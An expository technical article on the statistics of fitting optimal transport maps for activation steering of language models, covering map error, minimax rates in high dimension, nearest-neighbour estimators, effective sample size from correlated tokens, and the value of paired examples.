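# How many examples a reliable transport map for editing activations needs

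## Transport maps between sets of activations, and what a reliable one is

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers the model computes as it produces each word, without changing its weights. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The average of these vectors over the tokens of a text is also called an activation. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, steered two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, away from toxic language. Their activations have 2,304 and 2,048 coordinates, respectively, while those of many models with seven or eight billion parameters have 4,096.

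At a chosen layer, Makarov's code replaces every activation x with x + αd(x), where d(x) is a push and α is a strength that the user sets. It does this at both the prompt tokens and the tokens the model generates, and the later layers use the edited vector. The most common push, called the mean shift, is the same for every x. It is the mean of the activations on the wanted kind of text minus the mean on the unwanted kind. Other pushes depend on x. In both cases, T(x) = x + d(x) is a function that takes one activation and returns another, and whoever fits it has to choose which function to use.

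The data for that decision come in two sets. Makarov took 2,000 online comments labelled toxic and 2,000 with no toxicity label, ran both sets through the model and recorded the activations. No comment in one set is a rewrite of a comment in the other. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) introduced Activation Transport in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. They averaged the activations over each sentence and treated the averages as independent draws from two distributions, with sample sizes "in the order of hundreds". *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same averaging. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

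The source, P, is the distribution of the activations to be changed, and the target, Q, is the distribution they should resemble. In the running case, activations have dimension d = 4,096, and there are n = 2,000 unpaired examples from each distribution.

### Moving one distribution onto another

If X is a random draw from P, the distribution of T(X) is the pushforward of P under T, written T#P. T is a transport map from P to Q when T#P = Q, which means that the share of edited activations landing in any region equals the share of Q in that region.

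Usually a great many functions do this. In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked which of them is cheapest, with a pile of sand for P and a ditch for Q. In the version that matters here, the cost is the squared distance:

minimise the average over P of ‖T(x) − x‖², among all T with T#P = Q.

The minimiser is called the Monge map, T0, and it does not always exist. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives an example in which P has all its mass at 0, and Q has half its mass at −1 and half at +1. A function has to send 0 to a single point, so no function turns P into Q.

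Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle in 1942 by letting mass split. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X alone follows P and Y alone follows Q. A coupling always exists, since X and Y can be independent. The Kantorovich problem is to find the coupling with the smallest average ‖X − Y‖². That minimum is W2²(P, Q), and its square root W2 is the Wasserstein distance between P and Q. The distance is zero only when P and Q are equal, and it obeys the triangle inequality.

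By Brenier's theorem, the two problems have the same solution when P has a density and both distributions have finite second moments. There is then exactly one optimal coupling, and it has the form (X, T0(X)), where T0 is the gradient of a convex function. Conversely, any gradient of a convex function that pushes P to Q is the Monge map, so we can recognise the optimal map without comparing it with all the others.

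In one dimension, the Monge map is the derivative of a convex function, which never decreases, so the map keeps the points in order. It sends the median of P to the median of Q, the 90th percentile to the 90th percentile, and so on. In higher dimensions, the equivalent property is that no group of points could lower the total squared distance to their destinations by swapping those destinations in a cycle. A linear map has this property if and only if its matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so it can stretch the points along perpendicular axes but can't rotate them.

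Suppose that, in a single coordinate, the source is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The order-preserving map is T0(x) = 3 + 2x, the derivative of the convex function 3x + x². It moves an activation at 1 (the 84th percentile of the source) to 5 (the 84th percentile of the target). Its average squared displacement, the average of (3 + x)², is 9 + 1 = 10, so W2² = 10. The reflected map 3 − 2x produces the same target distribution, but it sends 1 to 1 and −1 to 5, and its average squared displacement is 18.

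With two samples of n points each, there is always a best coupling that is a one-to-one matching, and standard algorithms can find it. But the matching covers only the 2,000 recorded activations, so it can't be used for steering, which has to act on activations the model has never produced before. Hütter and Rigollet (2019) put this first among the difficulties of the subject in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*. Any method that fits a transport map needs a rule for the space between the examples, and the methods differ mostly in that rule.

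### The error of a fitted map

The usual measure of quality for a map T̂ fitted on samples is the map error, the average over P of ‖T̂(x) − T0(x)‖². The term being averaged is the squared distance between where T̂ and the Monge map T0 send a source activation x.

A small map error guarantees a good match of distributions, and the proof takes one step. Draw X from P and look at the pair (T̂(X), T0(X)). The left member follows T̂#P and the right member follows Q, so the pair is a coupling of those two distributions. W2² is the least average squared distance over all couplings, and this is one of them. Hence

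W2²(T̂#P, Q) ≤ the average over P of ‖T̂(x) − T0(x)‖² = map error.

Doing nothing is a handy yardstick here. The map that leaves every activation alone has a map error equal to the average of ‖x − T0(x)‖², which is W2²(P, Q) itself. A fitted map with a larger error than that is a worse estimate of T0 than no edit at all. The one-dimensional example gives these values:

| Map | Edited activations (mean, standard deviation) | Average squared displacement | Map error | W2² to the target |
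|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit, x | 0, 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| mean shift, x + 3 | 3, 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Monge map, 3 + 2x | 3, 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| reflection, 3 − 2x | 3, 2 | 18 | 16 | 0 |

The last row shows that the inequality does not hold in reverse. The reflection matches the target perfectly, but it is a worse estimate of the Monge map than leaving the activations unchanged.

In high dimension, a map can match the target distribution exactly and still have a large map error. Let P and Q both be the standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions. The Monge map is the identity, since nothing needs to move. Suppose an edit instead groups the coordinates into 2,048 pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees. A rotation leaves this Gaussian unchanged, so W2 between the edited activations and the target is exactly 0. But every point other than the origin moves by √2 times its length, so the map error is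 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. This is also the mean squared distance between two independent draws from the Gaussian, so by map error the rotation does no better than replacing each activation with one from an unrelated text. A test that compares only the two distributions would not detect this error.

### What unpaired examples leave open

The rotation and the reflection are examples of a general result. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman, 2025) states, as part of Brenier's theorem, that when P and Q both have densities, every transport map from P to Q has the form T0(S(x)), where S moves points around but leaves the distribution P unchanged. For the reflection above, S is x → −x. Samples from P and Q give no information about S, because P and Q are the same whichever S is used.

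For steering, this means that the data do not determine which non-toxic activation is the counterpart of a given toxic one, and more data would not help. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in image translation, where systems that learn only to match distributions can turn a handwritten digit into a rotated version of a different digit. Under mild conditions, the points of any continuous distribution can be rearranged in this way without changing the distribution. The paper shows that a single pair of known counterparts is enough to identify the true map if that map exists, is smooth and invertible, and has a suitable pattern in which each input coordinate affects only a limited set of output coordinates. Such a pattern is plausible for images, where many changes are local, but assuming it for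 the coordinates of an activation would need separate justification.

Optimal transport assumes that the counterpart of x is T0(x), where T0 is the map that makes the total movement smallest. How good this assumption is depends on the field. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe its use in single-cell biology, where sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell on two days. Biologists assume that the population moved by the optimal map between two nearby times. There is a physical reason to believe this, because a cell cannot change much in a few hours.

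That reason does not apply to steering, because a toxic comment does not develop into a non-toxic one over time and need not have a true counterpart. Least displacement is still a sensible default, because the user wants to change one property of the text and keep the rest, and T0 is the transport map closest on average to no edit. But this relies on squared distance between activations to measure how much has changed, and a short move in one direction may affect the later layers more than a long move in another.

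Requiring an exact match can also do harm by itself. Suppose 30% of the toxic comments and 10% of the non-toxic ones are about politics, and that political activations occupy a separate region. Any map with T#P = Q, including the Monge map, must then move at least two thirds of the toxic comments' political activations out of that region. This changes the subject of those comments, when the user only wanted them to be politer. Choosing two sets of text that differ in toxicity and little else reduces this problem more than any choice of estimator.

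### Three standards of reliability

"Reliable" can mean at least three things for a fitted map, and a map can meet one of them while failing the others.

A fitted map T̂ can be reliable in the sense of being close to its population version T*, the map that the same method would return with unlimited examples. This means that the average over P of ‖T̂(x) − T*(x)‖² is small, so a fresh sample of the same size would give nearly the same map. For a method that aims at the Monge map, T* = T0. For the mean shift, T* adds the exact difference of the two means, which in the example above still leaves the standard deviation at 1 when it should be 2.

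*Match with the target.* Here the edited activations should be distributed like Q, so W2(T̂#P, Q) should be small. By the triangle inequality and the coupling argument,

W2(T̂#P, Q) ≤ (average over P of ‖T̂(x) − T*(x)‖²)^½ + W2(T*#P, Q).

More examples shrink the first term on the right but not the second, which is a property of the method. The second term is zero for the Monge map and generally above zero for the entropic map, which sends each point to its average destination under a deliberately blurred coupling.

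*Behaviour.* The model should write what the user intended and otherwise work as before. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues link this to how well the distributions match, because generative models are brittle and a constant shift can carry activations outside the range seen in training. The argument is plausible, but Makarov's results show that a worse match with the target can reduce toxicity further, although it also makes the text less fluent. At strength 1, the mean shift moves the mean of the source examples exactly onto the target mean, and at strength 3 it overshoots by twice the difference between them. Toxicity kept falling as the strength rose. At strength 3, the mean toxicity score of the continuations had dropped from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite, but median perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another model) was about a third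 higher than without steering.

Producing the intended behaviour does not prove that a map is accurate either. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues cut the toxicity of Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 5.5 with their 32 sentences per side. They also discarded the low toxicity scores of two rival methods because those methods had damaged the model, and a damaged model can score low by producing random sentences, which are not toxic.

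Statistical theory directly bounds closeness. It also bounds the match with the target, through the inequality above, if someone works out or measures the second term. It does not cover behaviour, so the user has to test the steered model's output separately. The closeness guarantee applies only to the average error over P, the distribution of the fitting examples. In Makarov's experiments, about three quarters of the activations that the push acted on came from text the model had generated under steering. Those activations follow a different distribution from the activations of the prompts, so a bound on the average error over P does not automatically apply to them.

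### Two sources of error, and the minimax rate

The distance between a fitted map T̂ and the Monge map T0 has two parts. Estimation error is the gap between T̂ and T*, which comes from having few examples. Approximation error is the gap between T* and T0, which arises because the chosen family of maps may not contain T0.

The one-dimensional example separates approximation error from estimation error. A mean shift fitted on n examples per side has an expected map error of 1 + 5/n. The 1 is approximation error, which comes from ignoring the change in spread. The 5/n is estimation error, the combined variance of the two sample means (1/n for the source and 4/n for the target). Estimation error is 0.16 at n = 32 and 0.0025 at n = 2,000, but the total never falls below 1. A richer family that also rescales would remove the 1 but add one more number to estimate, which is clearly worthwhile in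 one dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, some families that look just as natural have millions of numbers to estimate, and they can add more estimation error than the approximation error they remove.

The minimax rate describes how well any method could do on a class of problems, such as all pairs of distributions whose Monge map has a certain smoothness. Each estimator has a worst-case error, which is its expected map error on the pair in the class where that error is largest. The minimax rate is how fast the smallest worst-case error achievable by any estimator falls as n grows. If the rate is slow, a better algorithm can't speed it up, and the only remedies are more data or a stronger assumption that shrinks the class.

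How fast the map error falls with the number of examples, n, depends heavily on which maps are considered. Chewi and colleagues prove an error of order 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, when a fixed number of parameters describes the candidate maps and both the maps and P meet regularity conditions. Hütter and Rigollet show that without such a restriction on the maps, no estimator can be uniformly better than n^(−2/d), where the exponent approaches zero as the dimension d grows.

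However, a rate alone does not determine the error, because it omits a constant. In Hütter and Rigollet's results, that constant may depend on everything except n, including the dimension. With 4,096 independent coordinates like the one in the example, the estimation error of the mean shift is 5 × 4,096/n. This is still of order 1/n, but at n = 2,000 it is about 10, compared with 0.0025 for a single coordinate. The error of making no edit is 40,960, so an estimation error of 10 is relatively small and the fitted shift is very close to the exact one. The approximation error is 4,096, or 400 times the estimation error.

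The sample in the running case is much less adequate for richer maps. The 2,000 source activations vary around their mean in at most 1,999 of the 4,096 independent directions. The sample has no variation in the remaining 2,097 or more, so how a fitted map stretches or squeezes activations there depends on the method's assumptions.

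## How many examples an unrestricted map needs

Where a sample shows no variation, a fitted map depends on its method's assumptions. One of the weakest assumptions with a full theory is smoothness, which means that activations close together before the edit should stay fairly close after it. Hütter and Rigollet worked out how accurately anyone can estimate the Monge map T0 under this assumption. A few thousand examples are useful in a few dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the guaranteed error hardly falls as examples are added.

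### The rate for smooth maps

Leaving a few technicalities aside, the theorem covers every pair of distributions that meets the following conditions, for constants M and R fixed in advance:

- P has a density on the unit cube [0, 1]^d that lies between 1/M and M everywhere, so the cube has no empty regions and no sharp concentrations.
- T0 is the gradient of a convex function and maps the cube onto itself. The eigenvalues of its Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives) lie between 1/M and M, so T0 never flattens a direction or stretches it without limit.
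- T0 has α derivatives, all of size at most R. Here α ≥ 1 stands for smoothness, not for steering strength, and it need not be a whole number.

The smallest worst-case map error that any estimator can achieve over this class is of order

n^(−2α/(2α − 2 + d)), or 1/n if that is larger,

up to a factor of (log n)². From three dimensions upwards, the first expression is the larger one. With d = 10 and α = 2, for example, the error falls like n^(−1/3).

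The map is unrestricted when α = 1, meaning the user assumes only that T0 is a Monge map and that it stretches distances by bounded factors. The smoothness condition then adds essentially nothing to the bounds on the Jacobian, and the rate becomes n^(−2/d).

### Why no estimator can do better

The lower bound is proved by constructing a family of maps. Let P be uniform on the cube, and divide each side of the cube into m equal parts, which gives m^d small cells. The identity map is the gradient of the convex function ½‖x‖². In each cell, we either add a small smooth bump to this function or leave it unchanged. Each bump fades to zero at the edge of its cell, so it only moves activations around inside that cell. These choices give 2^(m^d) different maps.

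Smoothness limits the height of the bumps. A bump of width 1/m and height h has a k-th derivative of order hm^k. Its (α+1)-th derivative is the α-th derivative of the map, which has to stay bounded, so h can be at most of order m^(−(α+1)). A bump of this height moves the activations in its cell by about m^(−α) and changes the target density there by a fraction of about m^(−(α−1)).

Hütter and Rigollet then weigh how far apart the maps are against how much the samples reveal:

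1. A standard lemma from coding theory makes it possible to keep at least 2^(m^d/8) of the maps such that any two of them differ in at least an eighth of the cells. The average squared distance between any two of these maps is then at least of order m^(−2α).
2. The evidence in one example, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the possible targets, is of order m^(−2(α−1)). This is the square of the density change, because the increases and decreases inside a cell cancel to first order. All n examples together supply n times as much.
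3. Picking the right map out of 2^(m^d/8) takes evidence of order m^d. The samples fall short when n·m^(−2(α−1)) is below that, and the two sides balance at m = n^(1/(2α−2+d)).

With that many cells, every estimator gets a substantial share of the switches wrong for at least one of the maps. Its error on that map is then at least of order m^(−2α), the rate in the theorem.

When α = 1, each bump changes the density by a fixed fraction, so learning its switch takes at least about one example in that cell. With n examples, we can therefore resolve about n cells, each with a width of n^(−1/d), and the error is the square of that width. In 4,096 dimensions, cutting every coordinate in half once produces 2^4,096 cells, or about 10^1,233, so 2,000 examples leave practically all of them empty.

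Hütter and Rigollet explain the unusual exponent by comparing the problem to estimating an antiderivative. Samples give information about the density of Q, which depends on the derivatives of T0. The map error is measured on T0 itself, and integrating the derivatives to get T0 averages out fine-scale mistakes. Estimating the map is therefore slightly easier than estimating the density. If the densities have s derivatives, the best rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for a density and n^(−2(s+1)/(2s+d)) for the map. With s = 1 and d = 4,096, the exponents are −2/4,098 and −4/4,098, so the advantage doesn't help in practice.

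### Matching the samples and copying the nearest neighbour

*Stability Bounds for Smooth Optimal Transport Maps and their Statistical Implications* (Balakrishnan and Manole, 2025) shows that a very simple method reaches the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, when α = 1. Its main tool is a stability bound, an inequality which ensures that good estimates of P and Q lead to a good estimate of T0.

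Let a and b be lower and upper limits on the factors by which T0 stretches distances. Let P̂ and Q̂ be any estimates of the two distributions, such as the samples themselves, and let (X, Y) be a pair drawn from the optimal coupling of P̂ and Q̂. Then

average of ‖Y − T0(X)‖² ≤ b² W2²(P̂, P) + (b/a) W2²(Q̂, Q) + 2b W2(P̂, P) W2(Q̂, Q).

If T0 is a pure shift, then a = b = 1 and the right-hand side is (W2(P̂, P) + W2(Q̂, Q))².

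The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the user knows P exactly and only has to estimate Q. Let φ be the convex function whose gradient is T0, and let φ*(y) be the largest value of ⟨x, y⟩ − φ(x) over all x, where ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product. Define the gap

G(x, y) = φ(x) + φ*(y) − ⟨x, y⟩.

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when y = T0(x). The limits on stretching keep it between ‖y − T0(x)‖²/(2b) and ‖y − T0(x)‖²/(2a), so G is within constant factors of the squared error and can be used in its place.

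The averages of φ(x) and φ*(y) are the same for every coupling of P and Q̂, so the average of G depends on the coupling only through the average of ⟨x, y⟩. The coupling with the least average squared distance also has the largest average inner product, and therefore the smallest average gap. In particular, its average gap is no larger than that of the coupling that sends x to T0(x) and then moves from there to Q̂ along the optimal coupling of Q and Q̂. This second coupling can't be computed without knowing T0, but its average gap is at most W2²(Q̂, Q)/(2a). Combining this with the lower limit on G gives an average squared error of at most (b/a) W2²(Q̂, Q). The argument requires smoothness only of the true map, not of the fitted one.

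The estimator has nothing to tune. It first computes the optimal one-to-one matching between the two samples. To edit a new activation, it finds the nearest recorded source activation and returns that activation's partner.

The stability bound implies that the error on the recorded activations is of the same order as W2² between a sample and its distribution, which falls like n^(−2/d) when d is above 4. The error on new activations also depends on two other quantities. The first is the average squared distance from a new activation to the nearest recorded one, which also falls like n^(−2/d). The second is the largest share of P that has the same recorded activation as its nearest neighbour, which is at most of order (log n)/n. Together these bounds give a map error of order n^(−2/d) log n. Balakrishnan and Manole assume only a T0 with bounded stretching, a source without point masses, and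 slightly more than four finite moments, so P need not have bounded support or a density.

Gaussian distributions meet these conditions, but the constants can be poor. If the variances of both distributions range from 0.01 to 100 across directions, the general formula that Balakrishnan and Manole use allows b/a to be as large as 10,000.

In the Gaussian example with P = Q in 4,096 dimensions, T0 is the identity. The calculated squared distance from a new activation is about 8,192 to a typical recorded one and about 7,700 to the nearest of 2,000, so the nearest is only 3% closer in plain distance. The nearest activation's partner is therefore almost unrelated to the new activation, and the map error is within about 1% of 8,192, the error of replacing each activation with one from an unrelated text. Sending every activation to the target mean would give half that error, and making no edit would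 give none. The stability bound holds here but is too loose to be useful, since it allows an error of about 30,000.

### What the rate means for 2,000 examples

| Dimension d | n^(−2/d) at n = 2,000 | Factor by which n must grow to halve it, 2^(d/2) | Smoothness α needed for a rate of n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 32 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1,024 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 34 million | 24 |
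| 4,096 | 0.996 | about 10^616 | 2,047 |

The second column lists rates without their constants, so the 0.22 at d = 10 does not mean a predicted error of 22%. The column is useful for comparing sample sizes within one row. At d = 10, doubling the number of examples lowers the guaranteed error by about 13%. At d = 4,096, the formula gives 1 for a single example and 0.996 for 2,000. Comparing rows is riskier, because the constant changes with d.

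In Hütter and Rigollet's upper bound, that constant scales like M^(c₁d + c₂), with c₁ and c₂ at least 1. Even for M = 2, the smallest value the theorem allows, this is at least 2^4,097 when d = 4,096. They do not claim that this dependence is the best possible, and the bound holds only beyond some sample size that depends on d. So the theorem gives no usable number for 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 examples, but it does show that extra data would help little without further assumptions.

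Assuming a smoother map improves the rate, since the exponent tends to 1 as α grows, but a rate of n^(−1/2) requires α to be at least (d − 2)/2, which means 2,047 bounded derivatives here. Nobody could check that assumption on 2,000 examples. Extra smoothness is also hard to exploit. The nearest-neighbour map is piecewise constant, so it gains nothing when the true map is smoother. The estimator that Hütter and Rigollet analyse does gain, because it builds the convex function from wavelets (localised waves at a range of scales). However, they implemented it only approximately, on a grid with 65 points per axis. In three dimensions that makes 274,625 points, and they call such grids impractical even in moderate dimension.

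Activations with 4,096 coordinates may vary in far fewer directions, in which case a row of the table with a smaller d would apply and the map would need fewer examples.

### Targets in separate pieces

All these rates assume that T0 has no jumps, but it is easy to find pairs of distributions for which it does. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the example of a source that is one ball and a target that is two separate balls. Every transport map between them has to tear the source apart, so T0 jumps along the tear. The tear has no volume, but the jump violates the limit on stretching that the stability bound needs. Activations can produce the same problem when the target texts fall into distinct topics or languages. If the source has the same clusters in different proportions, as with the political comments earlier, T0 has to tear at least one of them.

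For unrestricted maps, Delalande and Mérigot prove a weaker stability bound that requires a reasonably regular source but no smoothness of T0. It limits the map error to a constant times W2(Q̂, Q)^(1/3), whereas the bound for smooth maps has exponent 2. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the weaker bound to derive a rate of n^(−1/(3d)) for d ≥ 5, in the easier setting where the user knows P and samples only Q. Halving n^(−1/(3d)) takes 2^(3d) times as many examples, which at d = 5 is a factor of 32,768, compared with 5.7 for a smooth map.

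This guarantee may be pessimistic, because nobody has shown that 1/3 is the best exponent. The exponent can't exceed 1, though, so this kind of argument can't yield a rate faster than n^(−1/d). In ordinary regression, a function without any regularity can't be learned consistently. A guarantee is possible here because a Monge map is the gradient of a convex function and so preserves order in a generalised sense.

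A user who only wants the edited activations to look like the target might ask whether some other transport map would be easier to learn. *The Fundamental Limits of Valid Transport Map Estimation* (Balakrishnan, 2026) measures a fitted map's error by its distance to the closest transport map from P to Q, optimal or not. This error is at least W2²(T̂#P, Q), so learning any transport map also requires learning the target distribution. For target densities with s derivatives, the error can't fall faster than n^(−2(1+s)/(2s+d)), even if the user knows P exactly. At s = 0 this is n^(−2/d) again. The limit applies to any fitted map, including a neural network that moves points along a learned flow.

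So giving up optimality gains at most a constant factor when T0 is stable, but it can gain much more when T0 tears the source. In Balakrishnan's example, the source is uniform on a disk of radius 1. T0 cuts the disk in half along a line and moves each half a distance c outwards, at right angles to the cut. Rotating the target by a small angle θ also rotates the Monge map's cut, so two thin wedges of the source, which hold a share θ/π of the mass, switch to the opposite half. With c = 3 and θ = 0.01, W2² between the old and new targets is at most 0.0012, but the average squared distance between the two Monge maps is about 0.115, nearly a hundred times as much. A map that keeps the old cut and rotates the pieces afterwards also reaches the new target, and its average squared distance from the old map is only about 0.0012.

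With an angle of order 1/n, the samples can't reliably distinguish the two targets. The worst-case error is then at least of order 1/n for T0 and at most of order 1/n² for the best alternative map. The danger of steering with a torn map is that the edits to individual activations near the cut can change completely from one sample to the next, even when the edited activations as a whole match the target well.

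### When some coordinates matter less than others

Hütter and Rigollet's theorem treats all coordinates alike, which is partly why its error rate worsens so much as the dimension grows. Ponnoprat and Imaizumi (2025), in *Minimax Rates of Estimation for Optimal Transport Map between Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, study the extreme case of infinitely many coordinates. If the map is only twice differentiable, the best possible error falls only as a power of log n. Increasing n from 2,000 examples to 4 million only doubles log n.

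The error rate can stop depending on the dimension if the map becomes smoother from one coordinate to the next. Let a_i measure the map's smoothness along coordinate i, so that a large a_i means little fine detail in that direction, and let A be the sum of all the 1/a_i. Up to logarithms, the minimax rate is then n^(−2/(2+A)). Ponnoprat and Imaizumi prove that an estimator reaches this rate when A is at most 2/3 and the a_i grow fast enough. For example, if a_i = 3i², then A is about 0.55 and the error falls like n^(−0.78). If instead d coordinates all have the same smoothness k, then A = d/k and the rate depends on the dimension again.

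In simulations with 100 examples, the neural estimator's relative error did not increase as the dimension went from 10 to 1,000. In 200 dimensions, the error fell roughly as fast as the theory predicts, or somewhat faster, as the number of examples rose from 50 to 1,000. These conditions were favourable because the true maps came from the class the estimator was designed for. The coordinates of an activation have no natural order of importance, so a user would have to find suitable directions first. Ranking directions by variance is an obvious start, but a map can depend in a complicated way on a direction with little variance.

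### Worst cases and particular cases

The minimax rate guarantees that for each estimator and each sample size n, some pair of distributions in the class is hard, and the hard pair may change with the estimator and n. The lower-bound proof uses bumpy distributions, unlike those used in steering a language model. The rate doesn't show that a particular pair of activation distributions is hard, and the Monge map for that pair may be close to a shift. So it is fair to object that 2,000 examples might be plenty for the map at hand.

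But a simple true map only helps an estimator that uses that simplicity. Suppose T0 is a shift, and P and Q are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 4,096 independent coordinates. A mean shift fitted on 2,000 examples per side has an expected map error of 2 × 4,096/2,000, or about 4. The nearest-neighbour map, fitted on the same data, has an error of about 8,200, because shifting one of the samples does not change which matching is optimal. Both methods estimate the same true map, so the factor of about 2,000 between their errors comes from the restriction to shifts.

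The same point holds more generally for restricted classes. Chewi and colleagues prove a map error of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension if T0 belongs to a class that the user has specified and the class is not too rich. A class is richer if it takes more functions to approximate every candidate in it to a given accuracy. The nearly 1/n rate for classes with a fixed number of parameters also requires P to satisfy the Poincaré inequality, which roughly rules out a source in separate pieces. The constants still depend on the class, and even the class of affine maps is very large at d = 4,096.

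The user can choose among several candidates using the samples. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider a finite list of convex functions φ, one of which has T0 as its gradient. The user picks the φ that minimizes its average over the source sample plus the average of φ* over the target sample. These are the first two terms of the gap G, and computing them requires no paired examples. The resulting bound on the map error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. If a 5% chance of failure is allowed, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the bound by 37%.

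This assumes that the right map is on the list, and the data can only partly support that assumption. If one sample of 2,000 looks like a shifted copy of another, T0 may be a shift, or a shift with bumps in a vast number of cells. Detecting a bump requires seeing how activations are spread within its cell, and almost no cell contains even one example. Departures that affect the whole sample in the same way are much easier to detect. For a roughly Gaussian coordinate, 2,000 examples determine the standard deviation to within about 1.6%, so a user can easily tell if the target is 10% more spread out than the source along that coordinate.

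## Counting independent examples and measuring dimension

Every rate so far depends on n, the number of independent examples, and most also depend on d, the dimension. The size of the stored data doesn't determine either one. A file of 200,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each may carry only as much information as a few thousand independent examples, and those may vary locally in only a few dozen directions.

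### Tokens from the same text

The running case has 2,000 texts per side. If each text has 100 tokens, the model computes 200,000 activations at the chosen layer. But the tokens of one text share a topic, an author and a tone, so their activations resemble each other. Let N be the number of texts, m the number of tokens in each, and ρ the average correlation between two tokens of the same text. If a single-token activation has variance σ² in some coordinate, the average over one text has variance

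σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m,

because each token contributes its own variance plus a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others. Averaging over N independent texts divides this by N. The mean of n independent tokens would have variance σ²/n, so the whole collection is worth

n_eff = Nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect.

| Within-text correlation ρ | n_eff, 2,000 texts of 100 tokens | n_eff, 10 tokens from each text |
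|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,503 | 18,349 |
| 0.05 | 33,613 | 13,793 |
| 0.1 | 18,349 | 10,526 |
| 0.3 | 6,515 | 5,405 |
| 0.5 | 3,960 | 3,636 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

n_eff cannot exceed N/ρ, however long the texts are. At ρ = 0.1 that limit is 20,000, and ten tokens per text already give more than half of it. Doubling the number of texts always doubles n_eff, so it is usually better to add new texts than to use longer ones.

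To estimate ρ, divide the average squared distance between two tokens of the same text by the average for tokens of different texts, and subtract the result from 1. This gives a single figure for all coordinates, which can be misleading. Activations change from token to token along a direction that encodes the current word, but may hardly change within a comment along one that encodes toxicity. The mean shift for toxicity depends mostly on the second kind of direction, where n_eff may be close to 2,000 even if the overall ρ is small.

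The formula is exact for averages, but a map that depends on x can need more examples. *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes*, by Kumar, Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), covers a related problem in which the data are one long sequence from the source and one from the target. In their error bound, the number of steps divided by K replaces the number of independent examples, where K is the number of steps after which the sequence's position is almost independent of where it was. They also prove that some dependence on K is unavoidable. Even with only two candidate maps, keeping the chance of failure to 1% can require a sequence about 0.9 mixing times long (the mixing time is a standard version of K), because a slow sequence can stay away from the region where the candidates differ.

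The same problem arises with activations, even though each one depends on all the earlier tokens and so does not follow the Markov model. Recording more tokens from a comment about football does not add examples about medicine. If 1% of the 2,000 texts are about medicine, anything the map does specifically to medical activations is based on 20 texts, however many tokens they contain.

### Mean pooling, last tokens and sampled tokens

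The usual ways of reducing a text to one activation, or a few, estimate different distributions.

| What is recorded | Distribution it estimates | Independent examples from 2,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the text's tokens (mean pooling) | Averages of whole texts | 2,000 |
| Last token | Activations at the end of a text | 2,000 |
| One random token per text | Activations of single tokens | 2,000 |
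| Several random tokens per text | Activations of single tokens | n_eff, for averages |

Steering usually edits single tokens, so a map fitted on text averages operates on a different distribution from the one it was fitted on. This makes little difference to the mean shift, because the mean of the text averages is also the mean over tokens when the texts have equal length. (If lengths vary, mean pooling gives a short text the same weight as a long one.)

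A text average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), which is 0.109σ² at m = 100 and ρ = 0.1. The averages therefore have about a third of the standard deviation of individual tokens, so many of the tokens to be edited lie far outside the range of the fitting data.

A map that rescales coordinates can also learn a difference in scale that does not exist between individual tokens. Suppose source and target tokens both have variance 1, but ρ is 0.1 in the source and 0.2 in the target. Averages over 100 tokens then have variances of 0.109 and 0.208, so the fitted map stretches every activation by 38% when it should not stretch them. A difference in text length has a similar effect. If ρ is 0.1 on both sides but the target texts have 20 tokens instead of 100, the map stretches activations by 15%.

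Using the last token's activation avoids averaging over tokens, and in a left-to-right model only the last token's activation can depend on the entire text. But many comments end in a full stop, and the activation there may not represent activations in the middle of a sentence well. For a map that will edit every token, sampling a few random tokens from each text gives the closest match to the activations it will edit.

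A map can match single-token distributions perfectly and still produce unrealistic sequences. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a source that repeats its current state (0 or 1) with probability 0.9 and a target that switches with probability 0.9. Both spend half their time in each state, so the identity map matches their single-step distributions perfectly, but its output still has the source's long runs of one state, while the target mostly alternates.

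### What paired examples change

Sometimes the user has pairs, such as a toxic comment and a polite rewrite of it. Jin, Chan and Ghosh (2026), in *Sieve Estimation of Optimal Transport Maps from Paired Data in Gaussian Spaces*, model each pair (x, y) as y = T(x) + noise, where the noise averages to zero for every x. Then T(x) is the average of y given x, so estimating T is a regression problem.

The advantage is clear from the squared error of a candidate map:

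‖T(x) − y‖² = ‖T(x)‖² − 2⟨T(x), y⟩ + ‖y‖².

Unpaired samples are enough to estimate the averages of the first and last terms. The middle term requires knowing which y belongs to which x, so without pairs the user can't compute the error and must rely on an assumption instead, such as least displacement. Unlike unpaired data, pairs also identify which non-toxic activation corresponds to a given toxic one.

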